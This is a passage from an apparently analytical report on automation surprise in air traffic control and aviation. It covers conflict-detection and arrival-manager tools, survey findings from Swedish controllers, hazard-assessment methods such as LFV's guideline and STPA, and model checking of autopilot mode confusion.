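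The 54 complaints about software versions probably apply most directly to decision-support systems, because they had little to do with flying. Pilots moved between aircraft that looked alike, and a format that had worked on one failed on the next. Staff face the same problem when they move between hospital wards or offices with different releases of the same tool. The aircraft rejected the entry, so the pilot could tell that something was different. Users get no such cue from an advisory tool that accepts the entry and calculates a different answer.

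## How conflict-detection and arrival tools surprise air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers rely on advisory tools throughout a shift, and two of these tools constantly revise their output. Medium-term conflict detection (MTCD) warns of predicted conflicts between aircraft, and is the kind of tool that produced the vanishing warning in the invented case. An arrival manager (AMAN) computes the landing order and times of aircraft approaching an airport. A controller may find that a warning has disappeared, or that a flight has lost its place in the landing order, even though its pilot has done nothing new.

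### How a conflict detector makes its prediction

Medium-term conflict detection (MTCD) predicts the path of each flight, including its altitude and when it will reach each point. It then compares the paths in pairs and lists any two aircraft that it predicts will come within a set distance of each other. The comparison is simple geometry, so the cause of an unexpected warning is usually in one of the predicted paths.

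In their description of the Swedish system, Meyer and colleagues divide the inputs to these paths into static ones and ones that change during the flight. The static inputs include how fast each aircraft type climbs and descends at different altitudes, the route and speeds in the flight plan, and constraints that bend a path around certain blocks of airspace. The changing inputs include the aircraft's position and ground speed, and anything a controller enters by hand, such as a new altitude. Their list, which they describe as simplified, omits wind, but wind affects any such prediction because it changes the ground speed.

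A small change in an aircraft's speed can make a warning flicker, as can a small error in its measured direction. Suppose two aircraft are flying at 480 knots, at the same altitude, on routes that cross at right angles. One is 64 nautical miles from the crossing point and the other is 71.2. At their closest, they will be 5.1 miles apart, so a tool that warns below 5 miles gives no warning. If a gust of headwind slows the first aircraft by 5 knots, it will reach the crossing slightly later, when the second aircraft is closer, and the predicted distance drops to 4.6 miles. The warning then appears, and it will vanish and return as the speed changes by about 1 per cent.

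Climbing and descending aircraft are harder to predict. If the tool predicts a climb of 2,000 feet per minute and the aircraft climbs at only 1,800, the predicted altitude will be 1,600 feet too high after eight minutes. Airliners usually need only 1,000 feet of vertical separation, so this error can create a false conflict or hide a real one. A table of typical climb rates will often be wrong by this much, because the rate also depends on the aircraft's weight and how the crew choose to fly.

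Meyer and colleagues illustrate a larger jump with two vertical profiles that the Swedish system calculated, only one of which took account of a military area. They explain that the system can produce both profiles for the same flight if particular parameters or inputs change, but they don't say which inputs caused the jump in this case.

Such a switch could make a warning appear or disappear, as this example with invented altitudes shows. An airliner is descending from 34,000 to 16,000 feet, and a military area that reaches up to 24,000 feet lies across its path. If the tool ignores the area, it predicts that the airliner will be at 20,000 feet when another flight crosses above it at 25,000, and it gives no warning. If the tool takes the area into account, it predicts that the airliner will stay at 25,000 feet until it has passed the area, and it warns of a conflict between the two flights.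 If a later input removes the constraint, the predicted altitude returns to 20,000 feet and the warning disappears, although both aircraft have flown on as before throughout.

Either profile could be right, depending on whether the military is using the area that day. The controller may well know this, but she probably cannot tell from the warning which profile the tool used, and without that she cannot judge whether to believe the warning.

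Controllers also have tools that use different assumptions about the same aircraft. The separation tool extends an aircraft's current course and speed in a straight line, whereas MTCD predicts its whole trajectory. If one of two aircraft is about to turn, the tools can give different distances between them, although both are working as designed. According to Meyer and colleagues, an important source of trouble is that a tool's assumptions may be very different from those the controller would have used. For example, a controller who has just agreed a shortcut with a pilot expects the warning to go away, but the tool keeps predicting the old route until she enters the new one.

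### What Swedish controllers reported

Sweden's air navigation provider, LFV, has studied whether automation surprises occur in practice. Meyer and colleagues reviewed a selection of incident and error reports from its control centre in Malmö. They found conflict warnings that were missing, misleading or unnecessary. They also found profiles that were wrong or kept changing, missing flight plan information, and flights listed for the wrong sequence of sectors. The causes included system errors, wrong inputs by controllers and badly set parameters. Some surprises came from confusing interfaces, which LFV improved after controllers reported them.

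The review shows that automation surprises happen in a control room where the tools only give controllers information. It cannot show how often they happen, because Meyer and colleagues do not state how many reports they read or how they selected them.

LFV therefore also surveyed en-route controllers in Malmö and Stockholm, who handle aircraft between airports. Matthis Fritz designed the questionnaire for a master's thesis at the Technical University of Dresden and based it closely on the one de Boer and Hurts had used with Dutch pilots. Its 20 questions covered each controller's most recent surprise, the tool involved and the traffic at the time. Both centres used the same software, Thales's TopSky, with the same manuals and procedures, so differences between versions are unlikely to explain the answers.

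When asked what had contributed to their latest surprise, 42 per cent of the controllers named a system malfunction, 23 per cent a lack of system knowledge and 23 per cent an unclear display. They blamed unclear and false displays more often than the pilots had. They did not regard fatigue as a factor and considered workload a minor one. In *Automation Surprise in Air Traffic Control*, a set of slides on the same survey, Meyer, Fritz and colleagues (2025) point out that controllers alternate their duties, rest every hour and can call for help when they have too much to do. Pilots in the middle of a long flight have fewer such options.

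The malfunction figure, like the one for pilots, may include cases where the software worked as designed. Unlike the airline survey, this one covered two centres run by a single organisation, LFV, which could compare such reports with the system's logs to find out how many were faults.

MTCD accounted for 80 per cent of the unclear or false displays, and short-term conflict alert (STCA), which warns of an imminent conflict, accounted for the other 20 per cent. One controller said MTCD surprised them more often than any other function: "it didn't indicate a conflict, then suddenly it did, and then it didn't again." Another wrote that it had not calculated as expected. These comments match the behaviour we would expect from the ground-speed example, though nobody has traced these events to their inputs.

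The 80 per cent does not mean that MTCD is four times as unreliable as STCA. MTCD predicts conflicts further ahead, so its predictions have more time to go wrong, and it probably shows far more conflicts in a shift. A fair comparison would need the number of surprises per warning. The percentage is also based on only about 11 controllers who named an unclear display.

The surprises clustered between 9 a.m. and noon and between 6 and 8 p.m. Traffic may have been heavier at those hours, or more of the respondents may have been on duty.

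### Where the Swedish figures conflict

The 2024 report lists 48 respondents, while the 2025 slides list 47. The published percentages fit 48 better, because 20 and 11 out of 48 controllers are 42 and 23 per cent, whereas no whole number out of 47 rounds to 42 per cent. The team may have excluded one questionnaire later. The difference hardly affects the results.

The reported frequency of surprises is a more serious problem. Meyer and colleagues' slides compare controllers with pilots and give two averages, 0.6 surprises per shift and one surprise every 2.6 months. The first appears to be the controllers' rate and the second the pilots'. But the Dutch survey found about three surprises per pilot a year, or one every four months, so the second figure does not match its apparent source. The slides also describe the second figure as the average "for all respondents", so it may not be the pilots'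 rate.

The two figures cannot both be right for the controllers. Someone who works 15 shifts a month would have about 23 surprises in 2.6 months at the first rate, but only one at the second. The figures more plausibly describe different groups, but this is an interpretation, and neither is safe to use as a base rate for another control room.

Even if controllers do average 0.6 surprises per shift, this doesn't mean their tools are dozens of times worse than a cockpit's, because the controllers' count includes milder reactions, which makes it much higher. The Dutch questionnaire asked pilots to recall a moment when they had exclaimed something, while Meyer and colleagues describe the controllers' reactions as curiosity, astonishment, mild irritation or passing confusion.

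The two sources also differ on the risk. In the 2024 report, Meyer and colleagues write that no surprise contributed to a loss of separation and that no controller considered any surprise a severe risk. In the slides, 4 per cent of controllers, which would be two people, associated automation surprise with a certain risk of losing separation. These statements are compatible if the two controllers saw some risk but not a severe one, and if the aircraft stayed far enough apart. Even so, the survey does not show that controllers saw no risk.

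Meyer and colleagues conclude that controllers contain surprises well by detecting them early. The answers support this for the surprises that controllers noticed but, as in the survey of pilots, could not include discrepancies that nobody noticed. Meyer and colleagues raise this problem themselves after interviewing five researchers in aviation psychology and safety, including Manzey, who helped develop the complacency model. They suggest that most discrepancies may go unnoticed because aircraft are often far enough apart for a wrong expectation to do no harm. If so, the low severity is due to this spacing as well as the controllers' alertness, and surprises might be more severe in a busier sector.

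The slides list mistrust as the safety effect of unclear and false displays. A controller who has seen several warnings appear and vanish for no visible reason may take longer to act on the next one, which could be real. A severity rating for a single event will not capture this effect.

### Surprise from information and surprise from action

Meyer and colleagues distinguish information-based surprises, which are common in air traffic control, from the action-based surprises of the flight deck. An information-based surprise comes from misleading or misread information, such as a false conflict warning. An action-based surprise comes from something the automation does, such as starting a climb the pilot did not want. Meyer and colleagues consider action-based surprises more critical because fewer safety barriers may remain when the user discovers the problem, which leaves less time to recover.

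When an autopilot climbs away from its assigned altitude, the aircraft is already going to the wrong place by the time the pilot notices. A false medium-term conflict detection (MTCD) warning affects an aircraft only if the controller believes it, works out an instruction and gives that instruction to a pilot. She can discover the error at any point before she speaks, and if she misses it, the likely result is an unnecessary turn.

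A missing warning is more dangerous, but other defences remain. The controller may see the conflict when she scans the radar. If she does not, short-term conflict alert (STCA) should warn her shortly before the aircraft get too close, and airliners carry their own collision-avoidance equipment. Medium-term conflict detection (MTCD) predicts conflicts so far ahead that an error in its output may have no physical effect for many minutes.

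That time helps only if somebody discovers the error early, and wrong information, unlike an unwanted climb, may look normal. Meyer and colleagues warn that a calculation based on incorrect assumptions can seem so plausible that the user never questions it. The false position of MH370 was plausible in this way. If a controller first learns of a conflict from short-term conflict alert (STCA), she has already lost most of the minutes that medium-term conflict detection (MTCD) should have given her.

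Surprises from other advisory tools are not necessarily as low in severity as those in Sweden. Most of these tools also produce information-based surprises, but few have an independent alarm as a backup. The severity depends on whether something else would reveal the error and how much time would then be left.

### Why the landing order keeps changing

An arrival manager may also revise its output because aircraft share a runway. When the tool moves one flight, it may have to move several others.

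Vanwelsenaere, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis on the Impact of Pop-Up Flight Occurrence when Extending the Arrival Management Horizon*, describe one example, the arrival management system for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Once an aircraft appears on radar, the system estimates when it could land and keeps updating this estimate. A scheduler then assigns landing times, first come, first served, and uses them to calculate when each aircraft should reach the point where approach controllers take over. En-route controllers have to deliver the aircraft there within 30 seconds of that time. They can slow it down or, if it has to lose more time, send it on a longer route or into a holding pattern.

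While aircraft are far from the airport, the landing schedule changes whenever their estimated arrival times do. A slight change in the wind can swap two flights due to land a few seconds apart. To stop this, the system has a freeze horizon, a line around the airport inside which an aircraft normally keeps its landing time. The main exception involves pop-up flights, which take off from airports inside the horizon. Most European arrival managers account for these flights only once they are in the air. By then the other aircraft already have landing times, which the scheduler may have to revise to fit the new flight in.

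The effects of one departure can spread to other flights. Suppose aircraft must land at least 100 seconds apart, and flights A to E can land at their scheduled times but no earlier. A pop-up flight then takes off that could land at 12:01:30, ten seconds before B.

| Aircraft | Original schedule | If the pop-up flight goes in by arrival time | If the pop-up flight goes behind D |
|---|---|---|---|
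| A | 12:00:00 | 12:00:00 | 12:00:00 |
| Pop-up flight | none | 12:01:40 | 12:06:40 |
| B | 12:01:40 | 12:03:20 | 12:01:40 |
| C | 12:03:20 | 12:05:00 | 12:03:20 |
| D | 12:05:00 | 12:06:40 | 12:05:00 |
| E | 12:09:00 | 12:09:00 | 12:09:00 |

If the scheduler inserts the pop-up flight by arrival time, B, C and D each move back one place and are delayed by 100 seconds. The pop-up flight is delayed by ten seconds, so the total extra delay is 310 seconds. If it goes behind D instead, it takes the full 310-second delay and no other flight's time changes. The total delay is the same in this example, but inserting by arrival time gives controllers three changed times to deal with.

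A change of 100 seconds is hard to absorb late in the flight. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers its last 100 miles in 15 minutes, and slowing it by 10 per cent adds 100 seconds. Vanwelsenaere and colleagues allowed no larger speed reduction in their model. A controller who had already slowed B to meet its first arrival time would therefore have to send it on a detour.

The word "freeze" can mislead. A controller who thinks it means that a scheduled time will not change has a false mental model of the tool, and is likely to be surprised when a departure from a nearby airport changes the times of three "frozen" aircraft.

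### What the Schiphol simulations found

Airports want to set the schedule earlier so that aircraft can lose time by flying more slowly at high altitude, which wastes less fuel than circling or making detours lower down. This requires a larger freeze horizon, which has more airports inside it and therefore more pop-up flights, those that take off within the horizon. Vanwelsenaere and colleagues found that pop-up flights made up 1.9 per cent of Schiphol's arrivals with a horizon of 120 nautical miles and 11.5 per cent with one of 200.

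They simulated 12 three-hour peak periods from summer 2015, each with 128 to 145 arrivals. To separate the effect of pop-up flights from that of the horizon, they also ran simulations with all pop-up flights replaced by longer flights and others with twice as many pop-up flights. The table gives averages per three-hour period.

| Measure | 120 miles, actual pop-up flights | 200 miles, no pop-up flights | 200 miles, actual pop-up flights | 200 miles, twice as many |
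|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of position in the landing order | 6.3 | 26.2 | 40.8 | 70.8 |
| Revisions of scheduled landing times | 0.9 | 8.9 | 24.8 | 43.5 |
| Descents disturbed by a new landing time | 12.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Low-level delay per aircraft, in seconds | 141 | 119 | 116 | 118 |

With the larger horizon and the actual number of pop-up flights, the landing order changed about once every four and a half minutes, compared with once every 28 minutes with the smaller horizon. Even without pop-up flights, the order changed 26 times per period. Vanwelsenaere and colleagues had tried to keep errors in predicting flight paths small, but the remaining errors may explain these changes, because the system had to set the order when the aircraft were further away.

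The larger horizon also reduced low-level delay by about 17 per cent and the extra energy used because of delays by 22 per cent. It nearly eliminated new landing times during the descent, probably because some aircraft start to descend before they reach the 120-mile line, when the system can still change their times. (The count of revisions must leave out changes made before the freeze, or it could not be lower than the number of disturbed descents.) Whether the schedule became more stable therefore depends on whose work is considered, because en-route controllers would see a less stable landing order while pilots would have fewer changes during the descent.

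van Beek (2026), in *Mitigating Uncertainty in an Extended-Arrival Manager Environment*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared freeze horizons of 14, 20 and 25 minutes at Schiphol. The simulations varied take-off times, departure routes and flight times at random and tested several ways of handling pop-up flights. One was back-of-the-line scheduling, which corresponds to the last column of the worked example.

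Van Beek found that planning earlier made the schedule less stable. Pop-up flights mainly disrupted the landing order, while flight-path prediction errors mainly caused repeated revisions to the times at which aircraft should begin their approach. Back-of-the-line scheduling with a 20-minute horizon gave a good balance between stability and delay. Longer horizons brought diminishing returns because uncertainty about the flights had more time to build up. Van Beek concludes that earlier planning will be feasible at Schiphol only if predictions improve or the scheduler protects the existing order.

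The two studies' results are broadly similar on the trade-off but differ somewhat on the causes, since the landing order in the 2017 simulations changed often even without pop-up flights. It is hard to say how much this difference matters, because the studies used different models and one defined its horizon by distance and the other by time. The 20-minute result is specific to Schiphol's traffic and should not serve as a default elsewhere.

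Van Beek and Vanwelsenaere and colleagues also give compatible advice on when to plan a pop-up flight. Van Beek found that including the flight in the schedule at take-off improved performance with both current and longer horizons. Vanwelsenaere and colleagues found that including it before departure, based on its estimated take-off time, helped only if the estimate was accurate enough. With the accuracy then achievable, they judged it better to ignore the estimates. When a tool uses an early but unreliable estimate, it can show the controller a place in the queue that it soon has to change. The same is likely to hold for other tools that rank or schedule cases, such as those that order patients waiting for an operating theatre.

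Neither study shows whether controllers would accept a landing order that changes this often. Vanwelsenaere and colleagues assumed that controllers always follow the tool's speed and route advice, and they switched off conflict detection. Real controllers have to keep aircraft apart at the same time, and may ignore an arrival manager that keeps changing the landing order. Nor does every position change surprise a controller, who may expect some changes and never look at others. The Swedish survey concerned en-route conflict and coordination tools, but the mistrust it found towards flickering MTCD warnings makes a similar reaction to unstable landing orders plausible. Forty-one changes in three hours could be tolerable or exasperating, depending on how many affect the aircraft a controller is working on.

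### When the tool recommends what to do

Newer tools propose solutions as well as reporting problems, which can surprise controllers in another way. Meyer and colleagues point out that a recommendation can clash with the controller's plan in its timing or its solution. For example, a tool might correctly find that turning one aircraft left resolves a conflict when the controller is keeping that space free for another flight. The experts they interviewed described automation surprise as "a conflict of strategies between the operator and automation". Although a human colleague can explain the plan when asked, the experts noted that one with unusual working habits can cause the same reaction.

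*Interface design for human-automation collaboration in highly automated ATC environments*, a Delft master's thesis, tested whether a display could provide such an explanation. Fifteen working controllers from the Maastricht upper-airspace centre tried a prototype that showed the automation's plans and reasoning. The results indicated that they could understand both. But the traffic scenarios were static, so the controllers did not have to follow an explanation while the situation and the advice were changing. Their evaluations also correlated with their general attitude to new technology, and with so few participants it is hard to tell how much of the favourable result was due to the display.

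In Sweden, Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025) propose a digital assistant that would carry out some tasks by itself while coordinating with the controller and keeping him or her informed. *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* presents it as a response to growing traffic and a predicted staff shortage. The paper describes a concept rather than a trial with live traffic, and the assistant would go beyond decision support. If it gave instructions to pilots, a controller might not discover a wrong assumption until an aircraft had begun to turn. Controllers would then face action-based surprises as well, with less time to recover than they have now.

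## Finding likely surprises before a tool is used

An assessor can look for likely surprises while a tool is still a specification, a prototype or a simulation, whereas incident reports and surveys reveal a surprise only after the tool is in use, and only if somebody noticed it. The assessor can have experts review together the information that users will rely on, or start from a dangerous decision and work out which false belief could lead to it. If the tool follows a small set of exact rules, a program can also compare those rules with what the user expects.

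### Why standard safety methods give little help

Air traffic service providers in the EU have to assess safety before they change their systems. According to Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues in *Stressing Safety Assessment Methods by Higher Levels of Automation*, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires providers to aim to identify every condition, event or circumstance related to the change that could cause harm, alone or in combination. This includes automation surprises, but when Meyer and colleagues reviewed assessment methods dating from 1949 onwards, they judged that 15 of 17 gave no explicit help with identifying automation surprise or poor situation awareness.

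The main reason is that the method does not help the assessor think of the hazardous event. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, the assessor lists a system's components, works out how each could fail, and traces the effects. The vanishing warning in the invented case may involve no failed component, so there would be no failure to list. In fault tree analysis, the assessor starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through combinations of causes. That event could be "the controller wrongly believes that the conflict is over", but somebody has to suggest it first.

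Most of the methods also assume that an event either happens or doesn't, and they link events in a chain of causes. Meyer and colleagues argue that this works poorly for surprises, because a user's awareness of the situation varies by degree and a surprised user may react in many ways.

The figure of 15 out of 17 is approximate because the paper's review is preliminary, and it introduces 16 methods but later counts 17. The 15 methods may still work for a surprise that an assessor has already thought of. For example, the assessor can analyse it with a fault tree as effectively as any other event.

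### LFV's guideline in four steps

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, calls hazards "unimaginable" if they are hard to find by going through a system's functions. Assessors usually look for these hazards by brainstorming, and LFV's guideline, which Meyer and colleagues developed, structures this brainstorming. The guideline treats the discrepancy of expectation as the hazard, and the surprise as part of the defence because it alerts the user to the discrepancy. It leaves out malfunctions because existing methods already cover them.

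1. Name the automated function by what the user sees of it, such as a conflict detector's visual warning.
2. List the critical cues, which are the pieces of information the user needs to understand the problem, plan a solution, time it and monitor the result. Include those needed to recover from an abnormal situation.
3. Assign each cue a "corruption mode", which is a way in which it can mislead the user or escape notice. Meyer and colleagues' examples are too early, too late, too many, too small, too poor, too silent and too similar to something else.
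4. Write the hazard by describing the situation, why the cue matters in it, and how the user's expectation comes to differ from what the automation is doing.

A hypothetical AI assistant recommends one instruction for each predicted conflict, such as "turn flight 412 left 15 degrees". The assessor first identifies the function, which is the line of advice shown beside each conflict.

The second step can start from what a controller takes for granted when she accepts advice. Meyer and colleagues suggest that she assumes the automation has understood the traffic, identified the problem and evaluated a suitable solution. The cues could then be the route the assistant used for each aircraft, the conflict the advice is meant to solve, the aircraft to turn, the size of the turn, the time by which she has to act, and whether the assistant found a solution at all. Some cues need splitting further.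 For example, an aircraft's "route" may mean the one in its flight plan, the one the controller agreed by radio, or the one she entered in the system.

Six cues and seven corruption modes give 42 combinations. The assessor can drop most of them quickly by keeping only those that could lead a controller to a wrong decision. Three that remain might produce these entries:

| | Outdated route | Swapped aircraft | No solution found |
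|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | The route the assistant assumed | The aircraft the advice is about | Whether the assistant found a solution |
| Corruption mode | Too late | Too similar | Too small |
| Situation | The controller has agreed a shortcut with flight 412 by radio but has not yet entered it | The assistant recalculates and replaces "turn 412 left 15 degrees" with "turn 421 left 15 degrees" | Two conflicts arise together and the assistant runs out of time on one of them |
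| What she expects | The advice allows for the shortcut | The advice is the one she has just checked | A line without advice needs no action |
| What the assistant does | Calculates from the old route | Recommends turning a different aircraft | Shows a small grey dash for "no solution" |
| Hazard | She gives a turn that solves a conflict on a route the aircraft is no longer flying | She turns an aircraft without having checked that turn against the other traffic | She leaves a conflict unresolved because she takes the dash for an all-clear |

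The assessor then adds the operational conditions, effects and consequences in the usual way. Meyer and colleagues distinguish three degrees of escalation. In the first, the user only has to correct an expectation. In the second, the user has to correct an input at the working position. In the third, which they call a "breakout", the user discovers the discrepancy after it has affected an aircraft's flight path. The outdated route and the swapped aircraft become breakouts if the controller speaks to a pilot before she notices the discrepancy. The missing solution fits the scale less well because the two aircraft carry on as before, so there is no unwanted action to observe.

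### The three trial workshops

LFV tried the guideline on three systems. In December 2022, two en-route controllers applied it to an AI assistant that recommended ways to resolve conflicts. One of them had already used the assistant in simulations. They found the method worked well, although it was still difficult to think of the relevant cues.

In October 2023, two controllers from the remote tower centre in Sundsvall applied the approach to a workplace where one person controls two airports through video images, radar, electronic flight strips and weather readings. They struggled to put their expectations into words, and even to say which parts of the workplace counted as automation.

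The third workshop, that December, covered a rule-based assistant that can guide an arriving aircraft from when it enters the airspace around the airport to the runway, and issue the landing clearance itself. Two operational experts, two designers and a human factors expert identified many hazards in a day.

The result is odd because a familiar display seems easier to analyse than a new assistant that performs part of the job. Meyer and colleagues' main explanation is that the tower controllers had used most of the systems for years and no longer noticed what they expected from them, while the newer assistants still seemed strange enough to question. They also suggest that people may not think of a display as automation, which would make their expectations of it harder to identify even when it is new.

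The trials cannot separate these explanations, because the workshops differed in other ways. Experts in the third workshop had just watched a live demonstration, which they said refreshed their memory, and had designers in the room to answer questions. LFV also judged the guideline mainly by how easy participants found it, and did not compare the hazards they identified with those from an ordinary brainstorming session. The workshops therefore show that experts can use the guideline, but not that it finds more surprises than other methods or finds the ones that matter most.

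Many advisory tools are more like the tower displays than the assistants, since a sales forecast or a risk score may have been on the same screen for years. Assessors of such a tool could involve someone who recently learned to use it and still remembers what seemed strange. Meyer and colleagues recommend simulator sessions, or recordings that experts watch while recalling what they were thinking. The tower controllers also thought recordings would help, as long as the camera showed the scene from the user's point of view.

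### STPA and the user's beliefs

Nancy Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) was an exception in LFV's review. It assumes that accidents can happen without a component failing, if nothing keeps the components' behaviour within safe limits. The assessor draws the system as a control loop in which a decision-maker, who may be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The decision-maker uses the feedback to update a "process model", which Meyer and colleagues explain as beliefs, and uses that model to choose the next action. The diagram therefore includes the user's beliefs alongside the hardware and software, so the assessor can examine how those beliefs might become false.

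In the case of the vanishing warning, the dangerous state is two aircraft less than 5 nautical miles apart at the same altitude. The controller can prevent this by turning one of them. For each action like this, an STPA analyst normally considers what would happen if the person failed to take it, took it when it was unsafe, took it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. Here, the unsafe decision is not to turn either aircraft while they are still in conflict.

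The assessor then looks for beliefs that would make this decision seem reasonable. The controller might believe that the aircraft will now pass at a safe distance because she assumes the tool removes a warning only when the conflict is over. If a filter can also remove the warning, her assumption is false, but the empty list gives her no reason to doubt that the aircraft will pass safely. The assessor can therefore require the tool to show, when a warning disappears, whether its prediction changed or it stopped displaying that pair.

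STPA complements LFV's guideline. An assessor using the guideline starts from the cues on the interface, so they may overlook a cue that should be there and isn't. An STPA analyst starts from the decision and works back to the information that would have corrected it, whether or not the tool provides it.

The control loop also shows that an advisory tool's model of the situation can be wrong, just as a user's can. In the case of the unentered shortcut, the tool's stored route is wrong even though the controller understands the traffic correctly. An assessor should therefore check how the tool receives the user's decisions, as well as how the user finds out about the tool's. STPA is qualitative, though, so it does not show how often users hold a particular false belief.

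### Palmer's altitude-capture case

If a tool has a limited number of modes, a program can search for situations in which a user's belief about them becomes false. Several researchers have tried this on an incident that Everett Palmer observed in a NASA study of 22 airline crews flying realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) recounts the incident.

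A crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel. This armed the altitude capture, which makes the autopilot stop climbing at the chosen altitude. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched from a mode that held the rate of climb to one that held the airspeed.

Three seconds later, the autopilot switched by itself to a third mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly, and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and with the capture disarmed, the autopilot would not stop the climb. Passing 5,000 feet, he said: "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

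His explanation was also wrong, because the capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The display showed the change by removing "ALT" from the window for armed modes. Nobody could have read this and reacted within a tenth of a second. But at 4,000 feet per minute, the last 1,000 feet take 15 seconds, so he had some time to notice the blank window afterwards.

### Comparing the autopilot with the pilot's model

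The comparison requires two state machines, each listing a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. One describes the automation and the other describes what the user believes about it. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) gave the pilot a simple and plausible model in which the climb mode determines how the aircraft climbs and the capture determines whether it stops climbing. Once armed, the capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it.

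This table shows the next state after each event, leaving out the altitude-hold button:

| Event | Pilot's model: no capture | Pilot's model: capture active | Autopilot: not armed | Autopilot: armed | Autopilot: levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture active | No capture | Armed | Not armed | Left out of the 1999 model |
| Pilot selects or adjusts a climb mode | No change | No change | No change | No change | Not armed |
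| Aircraft nears the set altitude | No change | No change | No change | Levelling off | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the set altitude | No change | Altitude hold | No change | Altitude hold | Altitude hold |

The autopilot has a levelling-off state that the pilot's model lacks. This alone doesn't cause a surprise, because a good mental model leaves out details that the user doesn't need. The pilot's model is adequate as long as this condition holds:

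*pilot believes capture is active* = (*autopilot is armed* or *autopilot is levelling off*)

Both sides have to be true or both false. In Palmer's case, the condition fails after three events:

| Event | Pilot's model | Autopilot | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the climb | No capture | Not armed | Yes |
| Pilot arms the capture | Capture active | Armed | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Capture active | Levelling off | Yes |
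| Pilot adjusts the climb rate | Capture active | Not armed | No |

The table omits the captain's earlier change of mode because adjusting the climb is harmless while the capture is armed. A few seconds later, the same kind of action cancelled the capture. The captain had probably made such adjustments many times without ill effect, which would have reinforced his model.

A person can find this disagreement by comparing the tables, but larger systems need a model checker, which is a program that tries the events in every possible order and checks the condition in every state it reaches. Rushby used a model checker called Murφ, which found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s computer. Test pilots in a simulator trial can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

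### What a model checker proves

When a model checker finds a disagreement, it proves that the automation, as described, can behave differently from the user's model, as described, and it lists the events that lead to the disagreement. That sequence may still be physically impossible. For instance, Rushby's description allows an aircraft to reach an altitude before getting near it, because he left out physical constraints to keep the model simple. An assessor should therefore replay the sequence in the tool or a simulator before treating it as a real problem.

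If the program searches every reachable state and finds no disagreement, then none is possible between those two descriptions under that condition. The search does not test whether the real automation matches its description or whether real users think the way they are modeled. Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot.

The method may be most useful for checking a repair. Leveson and Palmer had found the problem in the same case by hand and proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made this change, the checker found that pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed the capture while the pilot still believed it was active. He corrected that, and the checker found another surprise: if the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel while the aircraft was levelling off, the capture disarmed but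 the aircraft levelled off anyway. He then made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and the checker searched all seven reachable states and found no further disagreement.

Leveson and Palmer had warned that their change might have side effects, but they did not report the problem with the hold button in their manual analysis. A change to an advisory tool could also introduce a problem that manual analysis misses. For example, stopping a warning from flickering could delay its return when the conflict is real. Repeating the search after each change takes little work once somebody has written the descriptions.

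Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could flip at any time, and the checker found many disagreements. The checker found none after Rushby added a light that was on whenever the capture was armed, assumed that the pilot looked at the light before every action, and required agreement only after the pilot's own actions.

The proof assumes that the pilot always reads the light, unlike the real pilots in the eye-tracking studies. It shows that the light provides enough information for the pilot's next action, but a busy person may not use it.

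### When the same screen can mean two things

Some surprises would occur even if the user understood the automation perfectly. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe one that Degani had in his car. He set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic, then pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles. By the time he took his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was still on. He let the car slow on the ramp, but just below 40 the cruise control took over again. He lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

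Nothing in the car showed whether the cruise control was merely switched on or was waiting to take over at 40, yet releasing the accelerator had different results in the two states. Even a driver who knew every rule of the system would have had to remember what he had done ten miles earlier to know which would happen. Rushby notes that Degani and Heymann (2000) found a similar problem in an autopilot then in service, whose display could leave pilots unable to predict the results of certain actions.

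An assessor can look for likely surprises by grouping the states in which the screen looks the same. The screen provides too little information if two states in a group call for different decisions, or if the same event in each leads to different results that matter to the user. Suppose a conflict detector has a filter that can hide a pair of aircraft. The screen shows a warning only when the pair is in conflict and the filter isn't hiding it, and is blank in the other three combinations. The controller has nothing to do in two of these, but has to act when the filter hides a pair in conflict, so the tool needs another cue.

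In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues applied the same type of analysis to the two fatal 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019. They modelled part of the system that adjusts the aircraft's pitch. A pilot could stop the autopilot from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the control column, but pulling back did not stop MCAS, an automatic function that could also push the nose down. The behaviour followed fixed rules, but it appeared unpredictable to a pilot who did not know which system was active, and the Lion Air crew in the first accident did not know that MCAS existed.

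Barshi and colleagues did their analysis after the accidents, as Rushby did after Palmer's incident, so they knew which small part of the aircraft to model. They argue that designers could use the method beforehand. This is plausible, but explaining a known surprise is easier than finding one among hundreds of functions. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines these two techniques to try to identify such problems early in design.

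Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied model checking to a system used by drivers. They found 23 transitions whose result the specification left open and traced them to three main ambiguities, which are much easier to deal with than a long list of findings. Another check found 52 transitions, possibly including some of the 23, that broke at least one of their rules about what information the interface should give the driver. Neither count predicts how many drivers would be confused.

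### Tools that learn, and users whose expectations are unknown

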